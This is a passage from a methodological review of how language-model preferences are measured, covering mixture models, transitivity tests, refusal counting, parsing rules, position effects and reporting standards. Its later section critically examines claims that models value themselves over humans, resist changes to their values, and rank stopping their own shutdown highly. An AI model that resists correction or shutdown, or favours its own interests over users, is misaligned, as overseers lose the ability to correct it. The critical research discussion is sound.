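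Suppose two orderings have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and α is 0.1 in both. If x scores 2 points above y in the first ordering and 1 point below it in the second, the predicted probabilities of choosing x over y are 0.84 and 0.29. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.29, or 0.62.

A mixture of orderings can produce cycles even though no single ordering contains one. If a model follows A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each a third of the time, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with orderings in place of voters.

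To summarize the weights, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). It equals 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 2 when two orderings have equal weight. Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas gave three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of about 2.57. The 59% ordering tends to favor sparing children and pregnant women, while the 26% ordering favors sparing doctors and executives. On the same dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of 1.00 and GPT-OSS 20B had 3.86. Gemma's ordering resembled the 59% human ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

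The effective number depends only on the weights, so two nearly identical orderings with equal weight count as 2. It can't exceed 5, because the fit allows at most five orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 on the Moral Machine is close to that limit and may reflect it.

### Whether the extra orderings are real

If mixtures caused the violations of strong transitivity, models with larger violations should generally need more orderings. The published results show only a weak relationship:

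| Model and task | Median excess deficit | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 0.078 | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Moral Machine | 0.026 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Moral Machine | 0.086 | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 0.011 | 3.12 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, city populations | 0.063 | 4.86 |

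Across the 27 combinations with both figures, the correlation is about 0.31, with a standard 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.62. All eight combinations with an effective number of 1.00 fail the test for a single ordering with equal noise. A mixture can't explain those failures, since the fit found only one ordering, but unequal noise or interactions between particular items could.

Better evidence for mixtures comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest and compared the squared errors on the held-out pairs. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Adding random choice to the single ordering did not account for these gains. But the comparison didn't include a Thurstonian model with free variances, which might have achieved some of the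 same improvement with one ordering.

The gains on jokes and city populations were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the answers were close to a single ordering, but that conflicts with effective numbers such as 3.12 and 4.86 in the table. In those cases, the extra orderings apparently add little to the predictions.

The estimates have other weaknesses. Four of the 28 fits to language models did not converge properly, including Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine. When Chawla and colleagues simulated data with known orderings, the method recovered a single ordering almost perfectly, but with five orderings it estimated the scores of the less common ones much less accurately. Four of the published effective numbers are above 4, but their intervals are very narrow, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine, because they too assume that the fitted model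 is correct. The fit also pools answers from all eight conditions, so an extra ordering could partly reflect the assigned role.

A more basic problem is that different mixtures can predict the same pairwise choices. If a model follows A-B-C 70% of the time and C-B-A 30% of the time, it picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.7. A model with the single ordering A-B-C that guesses on 60% of its answers has the same probabilities, so more answers to the same questions would never distinguish the two. Asking for complete rankings could. The first model would give C-B-A 30% of the time, and the second would give it about 10% of the time if it guessed whole rankings at random.

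Mixtures also appear on questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city by population, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but interpret the Moral Machine mixtures as plural values. The statistics are the same in both cases, so showing that an ordering represents a value would take other evidence. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

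### A test that covers every mixture

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for mixtures without assuming a Bradley–Terry form. Five models chose the worse of two violations for each of the 21 pairs of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. Each model did this for six sets of violations with different levels of severity, each presented in two orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so the results contain no sampling noise.

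Any mixture of orderings must satisfy the triangle inequality for every three items:

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

An ordering that puts x above y and y above z must put x above z, so the left side of the inequality can't exceed 1 for any single ordering or any average of orderings. Probabilities of 0.6 for x over y, 0.6 for y over z and 0.4 for x over z satisfy the inequality but violate weak transitivity, while probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 satisfy weak transitivity but violate the inequality.

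Wasson and colleagues found that 36 of the 60 sets (60%) satisfied weak transitivity, compared with the 0.2% expected if each choice went in a random direction. Only 13 (22%) were consistent with any mixture of orderings. Thurstonian models, Bradley–Terry models and the mixture used by Chawla and colleagues are special cases of such mixtures, so none of them could fit the other 47 sets exactly.

The mixture test allows no margin of error, so a model with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 fails even though one ordering describes its choices very well. GPT-5.2 favoured one ordering with at least 90% probability on every pair in six of its 12 sets, yet only five of its sets passed the test. The 22% is therefore a poor measure of how badly mixtures fit, and the size of each violation would be more useful.

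Averaging can also make the answers look more orderly than they are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied weak transitivity and were consistent with a mixture. For three of these four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Part of this difference is harmless, since averaging over the two orders is meant to cancel position effects. But the average also combines six different sets of violations, which hides any real differences between them.

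### Why cycles can be rare

Mazeika and colleagues report a cycle rate below 1% for the largest models. This is compatible with the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, because most violations of strong transitivity are not cycles. If a model chooses x over y with probability 0.7, y over z with probability 0.8 and x over z with probability 0.6, the last probability is 20 percentage points below the 0.8 that strong transitivity requires, but the model still favours the first option in each pair, so there is no cycle. A mixture doesn't have to produce cycles either, as the 70/30 example shows.

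The rate of cycles also depends on which items are compared. Cycles are most likely among outcomes with similar utilities, and most sets of three from the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues are easy to order. Those outcomes form 20.7 million possible sets of three, so even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. Chawla and colleagues compared items of one kind, such as 50 jokes, and used smaller models.

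Mazeika and colleagues report GPT-4o's cycle rate as a logarithm, which corresponds to about 2.5%. When the same model judged long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), its cycle rate was 4.7%, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The cycle rate therefore depends on the set of items as well as the model. It also depends on the counting rule. A model that answers at random should produce cycles in 25% of cases, but Mazeika and colleagues found a rate of about 33% for their simulated random model, perhaps because of how they treat ties.

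A low cycle rate, or a test that fails to reject transitivity, doesn't establish that the preferences are transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by making a violation the null hypothesis, so rejecting the null is evidence that weak transitivity holds. Suppose a model picks x over y in 60 of 100 answers, y over z in 60 and x over z in 65. The test statistic is 8.1, above the 5% critical value of 4.23, so the data support weak transitivity. If the counts are 55, 55 and 60, the statistic is 2.0, which is too low to reject the null. The usual test wouldn't find a violation in those data either, so they leave the question open.

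With more items, the test uses the smallest statistic among all sets of three, so a few near-ties are enough to prevent a positive result. It also requires the same number of independent answers for every pair. A study of 50 items could meet that requirement, but the 500-outcome design could not, because it covers only 7% of pairs.

### What to report

A study that publishes a ranking should test whether one ordering fits the answers and state which noise models the test covers. It should report the p-value and the size of the misfit, for instance as the average gap between observed and predicted probabilities on held-out pairs. The study should run the test on the pooled answers and on answers from one prompt and option order at a time, because pooling can create or hide violations.

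Cycle rates should be reported with an interval, the rule for ties and a separate rate for outcomes with similar utilities. Resampling outcomes gives a suitable interval, because sets of three outcomes are not independent when they share members. The rate of strong transitivity violations also depends on how a violation is defined. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, Chawla and colleagues report an average violation rate of 5.7% in one place and 42% in another, presumably because the cut-offs differ.

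If one ordering fits poorly, the next step is to fit a model with unequal variances. Several orderings are worth publishing if they predict held-out pairs better than that model and reappear when the analyst fits each prompt separately. The report should then give each ordering's weight and list the outcomes whose positions differ most between orderings. If the extra orderings fail these checks, the study can still publish the preference probabilities for the pairs that matter to its conclusions, because those probabilities don't depend on any choice model.

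## Publishing the prompt set, answer options and parsing rule

Preference probabilities depend on choices that researchers make before fitting: the question wording, the answer options, how they access the model and the parsing rule. Confidence intervals treat these choices as fixed, so readers can judge the effect of the choices only if researchers publish them.

### Counting refusals

Suppose a model gets the same question 100 times. It picks outcome A 45 times, picks outcome B 25 times and refuses 30 times. The result depends on what the researchers do with the refusals:

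| Rule for refusals | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop them | A 64% (45 of 70) |
| Give half of each to A and half to B | A 60% (60 of 100) |
| Report three categories | A 45%, B 25%, refused 30% |
| Ask again until the model chooses | A about 64%, with no refusals in the data |

Dropping refusals assumes that the model would have split them like its other answers, while splitting them evenly between A and B assumes that a refusal means indifference. Both rules put the same outcome ahead, because each gives A more than 50% exactly when A has more picks than B, but they give different estimates of how strong the preference is. If the difference between the two utilities has a variance of one, the gap between their means is 0.37 when refusals are dropped and 0.25 when they are split evenly.

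Reporting three categories needs neither assumption and shows how much the refusals could matter. A's share would be 45% if the model had picked B every time it refused, and 75% if it had picked A. This range includes 50%, so we can't tell from the counts alone which outcome the model would favour if it always chose.

With 18 picks for A, 2 for B and 80 refusals, the results differ much more between the rules. Dropping the refusals gives A a share of 90%, while counting each as half a pick for A gives 58%. The 90% is also based on only 20 answers, and software that fits shares instead of counts would weight it the same as a share based on 100.

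Repeating a question after a refusal gives the same result on average as dropping the refusal, provided that each attempt is independent. At a 30% refusal rate, it takes about 143 requests to get 100 choices, and a file that contains only the choices omits the 43 refusals. If the second request adds an instruction such as "you must choose", it is a different prompt, and the study should report its answers separately.

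The refusal rate can also depend on how researchers access the model. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* collected 40 answers to each of 18 dilemmas from nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 74 of 720 times through Anthropic's programming interface (API), but made a choice all 720 times through the company's subscription command-line tool. In a later test, adding a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the question) to the API requests reduced refusals from 85 of 720 to none.

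### Turning a reply into a choice

Researchers read a model's answer in two main ways. They look at the probabilities the model gives to the first token of its reply, or they let it write the reply and extract the choice from the text. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews both, along with many other testing methods.

Using first-token probabilities takes little compute and has no sampling noise, but it can ignore most of the replies the model would give. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.06, "B" with probability 0.02 and "I" with probability 0.92. Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1 gives A 75%, based on only 8% of the total probability. The replies that begin with "I" could be refusals, or they could continue "I would choose B". A study that uses first tokens should therefore publish the total probability of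 the valid letters for each question. The method also doesn't work directly for a model that reasons before answering, since its first token is part of the reasoning.

Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the two methods gave inconsistent results on language tests, and others in which forced choices did not match free-form answers on values and political opinions.

Two parsing rules can read the same text differently. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* first used a loose rule that accepted an "A" or "B" anywhere in a reply, so it took a letter from replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". It then switched to a strict rule that accepts only replies beginning with one of those letters. The strict rule removed 41 of the 5,759 answers that the researchers could re-read, or 0.7%. But 40 of these came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and 26 came from a single dilemma with 39 answers,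 the one that the model was least willing to answer. The rules disagreed on 67% of that dilemma's answers, which the 0.7% average does not show.

A description of a parsing rule may also be too vague for others to reproduce the rule. Taken literally, the strict rule would accept a refusal that starts "As an AI", because it begins with the letter A. The researchers released the code, so readers can check how the rule handles such cases.

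Saving the full replies also makes errors easier to find. The same researchers give each model a decisiveness index, calculated like the one in the grafting study but from the observed choices and on a scale from 0 to 1. A parsing fault gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a false score of 0.11. After they found the fault in the stored replies and collected the answers again, the score was 0.80.

Some studies filter the choices after parsing. In the country experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, the test for differences between contexts uses only pairs of answers in which the model picked the same country in both orders. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this kept 92% of the pairs under the bare question and 72% for the Reddit post, so the test compares contexts after removing a different share of answers from each. The filter also makes preferences look stronger. If a model independently picks x 60% of the time in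 each order, it picks x twice in 36% of the pairs and y twice in 16%, so x's share of the remaining pairs is 69%.

### Answer formats and the neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how changing the format of a question without changing its meaning affects the answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with four-point scales. In one comparison they reversed the options, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In another, they compared requiring the number of an option with requiring its full text.

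They compared the resulting shifts with differences between people in 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. The shifts from formatting often exceeded this. Two countries drawn at random would typically differ by about 0.16, so the benchmark is somewhat lower than the usual gap between countries. However, the published formula multiplies each format's mean by its share of the sample before subtracting. With equal samples, that gives half the difference between the means, so the true shifts may be larger than reported.

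The models also compared 600 pairs of job application letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects of 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the cultural value. Asking for reasons had effects of 0.02 to 0.77, although Khan and colleagues measured the two kinds of effect with different formulas. Their published prompt asks for reasons before the rating, but its answer format lists the rating first. A model that followed the format would have given its rating and then explained it, so the experiment may not have tested the effect of reasoning before a decision.

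In a case study, Khan and colleagues tested the effect of letting a model decline to favour either side. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving the life of a person from one country with saving someone from another, for every pair of 11 countries, in both orders and three times each. One version of the questions had a four-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", and the other added "No preference" in the middle.

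Some countries scored higher than others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. The four-point scores need intervals before anyone reads them as a hierarchy, because random choices between the two middle options would alone spread 11 countries over a range of about 0.07. The five-point result is much clearer and bears directly on published claims about how models value lives.

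Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences come largely from the question format. A defender of forced choice could reply that a neutral option hides weak preferences. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may tick "no preference" on a form and still take tea whenever both are available.

This reply is reasonable, and it leads to predictions that a study can test. Suppose a model reports a preference only when the difference between its two utilities in that answer exceeds a threshold. On a forced choice it picks x 65% of the time, but with a neutral option it answers "No preference" in 100 of 100 cases. To be consistent with those answers at 95% confidence, the threshold must be at least about 2.3 standard deviations of the utility difference. At that threshold, the neutral option would hide much more than weak leanings:

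| Forced choice for x | Expected share of "No preference" |
|---|---|
| 65% | 97% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | about 50% |

Neutral answers should therefore become rarer as the forced-choice preference gets stronger. If a model stays neutral where its forced choices are lopsided, it is more likely following a rule, such as treating all lives as equal, whenever the format allows a neutral answer. GPT-4o was neutral on all 55 pairs of countries, which suggests it was following such a rule, unless all of its forced choices were nearly even.

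A weak leaning is more likely to be real if it stays with the same outcome when researchers change the order or wording, and if it reverses when they add a small benefit to the less favoured option. Until a study has made these checks, the safest course is to ask the question both with and without a neutral option and publish both results. Choice models with a separate probability for ties have existed since the 1960s, so researchers can still fit utilities when they include a neutral option.

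### Position effects

Always giving the same letter also looks like neutrality once researchers average over the two orders. Let p₁ be the share of "A" answers when outcome x is option A, and p₂ the share when outcome y is option A. The average is

P(x ≻ y) = (p₁ + 1 − p₂) / 2

The same two shares also measure the position effect:

d = (p₁ + p₂ − 1) / 2

A model that follows only the content switches letters when the order changes, so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and d is 0. A model that always answers "A" has a d of 0.5, while one that picks a letter at random has a d of 0, so publishing d next to P distinguishes the two. However, d doesn't distinguish a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for whichever option comes first. That would require a design that varies the letters independently of the order.

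Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant "A" as indifference, and they support this with an example. GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently picks the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. This is good evidence for that pair, because the position effect appears only when the two options are about equally attractive.

Their more general evidence is that averaging over the two orders improves predictions on held-out pairs across many models. But averaging would also help if the models had real preferences and a strong position effect. Suppose x's utility is 0.5 higher than y's, on a scale where the difference has a variance of one, and being listed as option A adds 2 to an option's utility. Without the position effect, the model would pick x 69% of the time. With it, the model answers "A" 99% of the time when x comes first and 93% when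 y does, so it picks x 53% of the time on average over the two orders. Data from both orders would predict the model's preferences better than data from one, even though the model isn't indifferent.

In this example, averaging stops the position effect from favouring either outcome, but it also reduces a clear preference to a near-tie. A choice model with a term for position, like the home-advantage term in models of sports results, could recover the gap of 0.5, but it would need many answers because both observed shares are close to 1.

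### Position lock

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* uses the term "position lock" for cases where a model's answers follow the option letter regardless of the content. The study gave models dilemmas in Korean, such as consistency against mercy, and asked for a single letter. Each model gave 20 answers with the options in each order. A dilemma counted as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders.

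Three models had low decisiveness, and the same three had the most locked dilemmas. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.986, but the paper acknowledges that this is largely built in, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the decisiveness index. The stronger evidence comes from reaching the same models by other routes:

| Model and route | Decisiveness | Dilemmas locked |
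|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, command-line tool | 0.34 | 61% |
| Opus 4.8, API | 0.66 | 39% |
| Opus 4.8, API with reasoning | 0.64 | 22% |
| Sonnet 5, command-line tool | 0.48 | 50% |
| Sonnet 5, API | 0.79 | 28% |
| Sonnet 5, API with reasoning | 0.67 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, client with a small answer budget | 0.06 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, API with reasoning | 0.63 | 22% |

A model that flipped a coin would look locked on about a third of the dilemmas, or about six of the 18, because the same letter would often win in both orders by chance. Opus's 11 locked dilemmas and DeepSeek's 18 are clearly more than this, but Sonnet's nine are not clearly more.

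Opus and DeepSeek went from a near-even split to much more decisive choices when the researchers used another route, which suggests that always giving one letter didn't simply mean indifference. The comparison is imperfect because a different route may come with different instructions, which could change the preferences themselves. In a separate test, adding an agent-style system prompt moved Opus's choice probabilities by 0.17 on average. The paper also doesn't treat the answers with reasoning as the models' true values.

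Each interpretation could be right for some pairs. The $3,000 example fits indifference, whereas a model that gives the same letter on all 18 dilemmas is probably not responding to their content. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by making one option gradually more attractive, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the money. If the letter still doesn't change when one option is clearly better, the 50% doesn't measure preference.

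Confidence intervals can make the problem worse. On one dilemma about fairness, Opus answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so its preference probability was 0.50. A bootstrap that resamples these unanimous answers within each order gives an interval from 0.50 to 0.50. A model that answered "A" and "B" ten times each in both orders would have an interval of about 0.35 to 0.65. Opus therefore appears to be indifferent with complete certainty, although its answers contain no information about which side it favours.

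Mixing the two orders before resampling would give both models an interval of about 0.35 to 0.65, which hides the difference between them. Exact intervals for the separate orders avoid zero-width intervals and combine to a range of about 0.42 to 0.58 for the average. Because this range describes only the average, the study also needs to publish the result for each order or the position effect, which is −0.50 here.

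### What the main studies disclosed

Four of the main studies published their question wording, along with much of their method:

| Study | Answers per order | Reasoning before the answer | Conflicting or unclear answers | Data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 10 | Letter only | Averaged over orders; a constant letter counts as indifference | Public repository |
| Khan and colleagues, case study | 3 | Rating only in the printed prompt | Averaged over orders and trials | Public repositories |
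| Trhlik and colleagues | 20 for countries, 10 for outcomes | Up to 768 tokens | Country test drops pairs that conflict between orders | Parsed choices, reasoning text and analysis code |
| *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* | 20 | Letter only, then repeated with reasoning | Strict rule; unclear answers dropped and counted | Replies and code, except Grok-3's raw replies |

Khan and colleagues don't report a refusal rate or a parsing rule. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they identify some models by a dated version but list GPT-4o only by name. OpenAI has served several versions under that name, so a later researcher can't be sure of testing the same one.

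Settings don't always show what a model did, either. With reasoning on at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned before 562 of 720 answers in English but only 150 of 717 in Korean. A study should therefore report both the size of the model's reasoning allowance and how often the model used it.

### A reporting template

Ye and colleagues collect recommendations from earlier work, such as recording model versions and experiment dates and checking unreliable output by hand. Khan and colleagues recommend registering experiments in advance, because a researcher who tries several formats could publish only the one with the most striking result. The template below combines these recommendations with the items that changed results in the studies above. Its entries describe an invented study that produced the 45 picks for A, 25 for B and 30 refusals.

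| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Full text of the question, answer options and any system prompt, in every language used |
| How the researchers chose them | One wording, registered before data collection; two pilot wordings and their results in the appendix |
| Model version | Full dated identifier; answers collected on 3 and 4 November 2026 |
| Access route | Provider's API, with the API version; no system prompt |
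| Temperature | 1.0; other sampling settings at the provider's defaults |
| Reasoning allowance | Up to 2,000 tokens; the model reasoned before 81 of 100 answers |
| Orders and labels | Each outcome first in half of the questions; labels A and B |
| Repeats | 50 per order; repeated requests only after network errors, of which there were two |
| Parsing code | Released script; two people read all 100 replies and agreed with the script on 99 |
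| Refusal rates | 30%, with 15 refusals in each order |
| Choices by order | Outcome A first: 25 for A, 10 for B. Outcome B first: 20 for A, 15 for B |
| Raw answers | Full text of all 100 replies, including refusals, with the recorded choice beside each |

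## Which claims about what models rank highest survive

The best-known claims about what language models rank highest were published without rank intervals. Later experiments give enough detail to check four of them: that models have a stable broad ordering of outcomes, that they put AI interests above people, that they favour the Global North, and that coherence and agreement between models grow with scale.

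### A stable broad ordering of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model's utilities hold up when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under five kinds of variation:

- **Language:** English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
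- **Framing:** other phrasings of the question, such as which of the choices the model would select.
- **Labels:** Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, or other pairs in place of A and B.
- **Software-engineering logs:** the usual question, placed after a long coding task.

They then correlated the mean utilities from every pair of versions. They describe the correlations as high and show the values in heatmaps, without intervals. They also tracked GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes through ten stages of a coding log, and the utilities barely drifted.

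These correlations are compared only with randomly generated utilities, an easy benchmark to beat. Suppose 90% of the variance in utilities lies between broad categories, such as disasters and small gifts. Two versions would then correlate at 0.90 even if the order within every category were random in each version. The checks therefore support a stable broad order for two models from one developer, but they can't show that the order within categories is stable.

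Work on newer models also supports the broad order. Zhou and Ackerman checked whether models assign higher utility to saving more members of the same religion, country or animal species. Across 21 combinations of model and topic, the rank correlation between the number saved and the utility averaged 0.9998, and the lowest was 0.9979. This is an easy test because it never compares one group with another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on the standard axioms of choice and found transitivity scores of 0.957 to 1.000. All the models scored lowest on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option shouldn't change the choice between the first two. A ranking built from pairs may therefore fail to predict what a model picks from more than two options.

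Trhlik and colleagues tested the ordering more severely by changing the deployment context. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96 over their 50 outcomes, which again supports the broad order. They also tested outcomes individually in 2,500 cells, each covering one model, one outcome and one pair of contexts. The outcome's rank differed significantly in 21.9% of the cells. They set the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, at 5%, so about 27 of the roughly 547 significant cells should be false positives if the test works as intended. For 60.8% of the combinations of model and outcome, the outcome's rank changed in at least one pair of contexts.

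A high correlation is compatible with this much reshuffling. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places each outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. The list includes 14 outcomes about human life, one averted death and one added year of healthy life in each of seven world regions. Suppose these 14 hold neighbouring ranks, and a change of context reverses their order completely while the other 36 outcomes stay where they are. The top and bottom ones each move 13 places, the next two move 11, and so on, which makes Σd² equal to 910. With n = 50, the correlation is 0.956. A model could turn its ranking of the world's regions upside down and still match the average that Trhlik and colleagues observed.

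The real changes were smaller than that, but they did vary by subject:

| Domain | Outcomes | Mean shift in rank, out of 50 | Significant cells | Mean rank correlation within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9 | 3.1 | 34% | 0.92 |
| Human life | 14 | 2.9 | 24% | 0.88 |
| Self-preservation | 4 | 2.7 | 22% | 0.94 |
| AI agency | 6 | 2.7 | 19% | 0.96 |
| Money | 11 | 2.1 | 20% | 0.94 |
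| World events | 6 | 1.4 | 7% | 0.96 |

Models differ widely in ways the averages don't show. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation between the orders of the human-life outcomes in the two most different contexts was only 0.42, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was at least 0.96 for every pair of contexts.

Some headline figures probably overstate the instability. The 60.8% figure would rise if the study added contexts, because five contexts give each outcome ten pairs in which to differ, and ten contexts would give it 45. The significance tests use bootstrapped ranks, which Hall and Miller showed to be overconfident when utilities are close together, so the false positive rate could exceed 5%. Letting the model reason first also increases the shifts. When Trhlik and colleagues reran the experiment on Qwen3-30B with immediate answers, as in the original design, the share of significant cells fell from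 29.4% to 18.8%. Even then, 20 of the 50 outcomes moved by five places or more.

Models rank broad groups of outcomes in a stable order. Nuclear war and mass extinction, for example, stayed near the bottom for every model. Most of the controversial findings, however, are about the order within a group, which isn't stable.

### AI interests above people

The abstract of *Utility Engineering* refers to cases where "AIs value themselves over humans". The main evidence is a chart that ranks 13 individuals by the utility that one model, GPT-4o, assigns to their wellbeing. GPT-4o itself comes second, after the education activist Malala Yousafzai and directly above "a middle-class American". Another AI agent comes tenth, above only Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. The claim about self-interest thus depends on the gap between second and third place, for which Mazeika and colleagues give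 no interval.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that more capable models score lower on accepting changes to their values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and measured whether the model gave lower utilities to larger flips. Acceptance scores fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.64. If the result rests on 23 independent models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.31, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Noise could still account for part of the trend, because less capable models have noisier utilities. Measurement error weakens the measured link between flip size and utility, so these models would appear more indifferent to large flips even if they weren't. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

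Trhlik and colleagues included four outcomes about the model's own survival, such as stopping an attempt to shut it down, and six about the powers of AI systems. They write that instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the two domains on which earlier work based its strongest safety conclusions. Their results by domain don't quite show this, because outcomes about animals moved more in the rankings than those in either domain, and self-preservation outcomes moved no further than those about AI agency. The differences between models are more informative. The self-preservation outcomes moved by 1.3 places on average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 4.3 for Mistral Small 4, so ranking these outcomes from a single context is much less reliable for Mistral.

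In the most striking example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of an outcome about AI self-modification varied with context. When Claude was writing a school essay, the outcome ranked above averting one death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions in the vlog script and in no region in the other three contexts.

In this outcome, an AI system "is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification", so ranking it highly favours restraint on AI. The example shows that whether Claude ranks this safeguard above a human life depends on the context, but it isn't evidence that Claude values AI interests over people. The count of regions may exaggerate the change. If the seven averted deaths have similar utilities, a small rise in the safeguard's utility could move it above most of them at once. Trhlik and colleagues don't say how many of these eight reversals are statistically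 significant.

A direct test would compare stopping a shutdown with each of the seven averted deaths in each of the five contexts, giving 35 differences per model. To keep the chance of any false result below 5%, a simple correction for 35 comparisons widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.2 standard errors on either side. Trhlik and colleagues have released the choices and fitted utilities, so other researchers could run this test without querying the models again.

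The claim that models in general rank their own interests above people is so far unsupported. The remaining evidence is a point estimate for GPT-4o, which comes from one wording and has no interval. Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model often chose benefits for itself, but the alternative was minor help for a user, not a person's life.

### A preference for the Global North

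In *The silicon gaze*, the largest study of geographic favouritism, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) audited GPT-4o-mini. Between March and May 2025 they sent the model 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" Some of the 311 comparisons were close to measurable facts, and others were purely subjective, such as which place has better vibes. The places were 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, cities in the US and UK, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

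The model had to answer with one name. Each pair of countries appeared once in each order, so comparing all the countries on one trait took 38,612 questions. A country gained a point for winning in both orders, lost a point for losing in both, and scored zero when the answers split. The resulting maps tend to favour rich Western countries. For example, France came first for artsy people and for bread, while most of sub-Saharan Africa ranked low on both. When the model was asked which country has smarter people, every high-income country was in the top group and Chad came last.

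Kerche and colleagues conclude that this bias is an intrinsic feature of generative AI. Their audit covers nearly every country and hundreds of questions, so the pattern can't be an accident of which countries or traits they picked. But the audit covers only one model and a single bare question format. Their evidence that the pattern extends to the larger GPT-4o is that its answers differed from GPT-4o-mini's by about 3% on one question, about which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Sending millions more questions to GPT-4o-mini wouldn't show whether other models share the bias.

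Kerche and colleagues report that repeating the same question gave the same answer 97% of the time. Trhlik and colleagues cite this figure as agreement when the order is swapped, but that agreement must be lower, because about 16% of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals. Kerche and colleagues asked about every pair because they found that transitivity did not hold, but they don't say how often it failed.

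Trhlik and colleagues tested fewer countries but more models and contexts. They measured the gap between the average rank of eight Global South countries and that of seven Global North countries, so a positive gap means the North ranks higher. The largest possible gap is 7.5 places. Llama-3.3-70B reached it on the two objective traits, democracy and life expectancy, where the gap largely reflects real differences between the countries. On the four subjective traits, the gap depended on the context:

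| Context | Gap with the original wording | Gap with the alternative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards the Global North in every context, though the vlog script removed most of the lean under both wordings. But Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the Global South on the subjective traits. These three models come from China, France and the United States, so the developer's home country doesn't explain the direction. Compared with its own average, each of the five models moved towards the South in the vlog script, the opposite of the shift described earlier for the bare question. An audit that uses only the bare question will therefore tend to find more favouritism towards the North than users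 would meet in other contexts.

The published intervals for these gaps come from resampling repeats and traits, so they don't cover the choice of countries. With only 15 countries, that choice matters. If rank were unrelated to whether a country is in the North or South, the gap on one trait would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 places. Averaging over four traits would reduce this to about 1.2 if the four rankings were unrelated, but would reduce it less if the same countries tend to do well on all of them. Llama's gap of 2.68 places is therefore between 1.2 and 2.3 standard deviations from zero, depending on how similar the four rankings are. The gap reliably describes how the model ranks these 15 countries, but it is weak evidence about how the model would treat the rest of the North and South.

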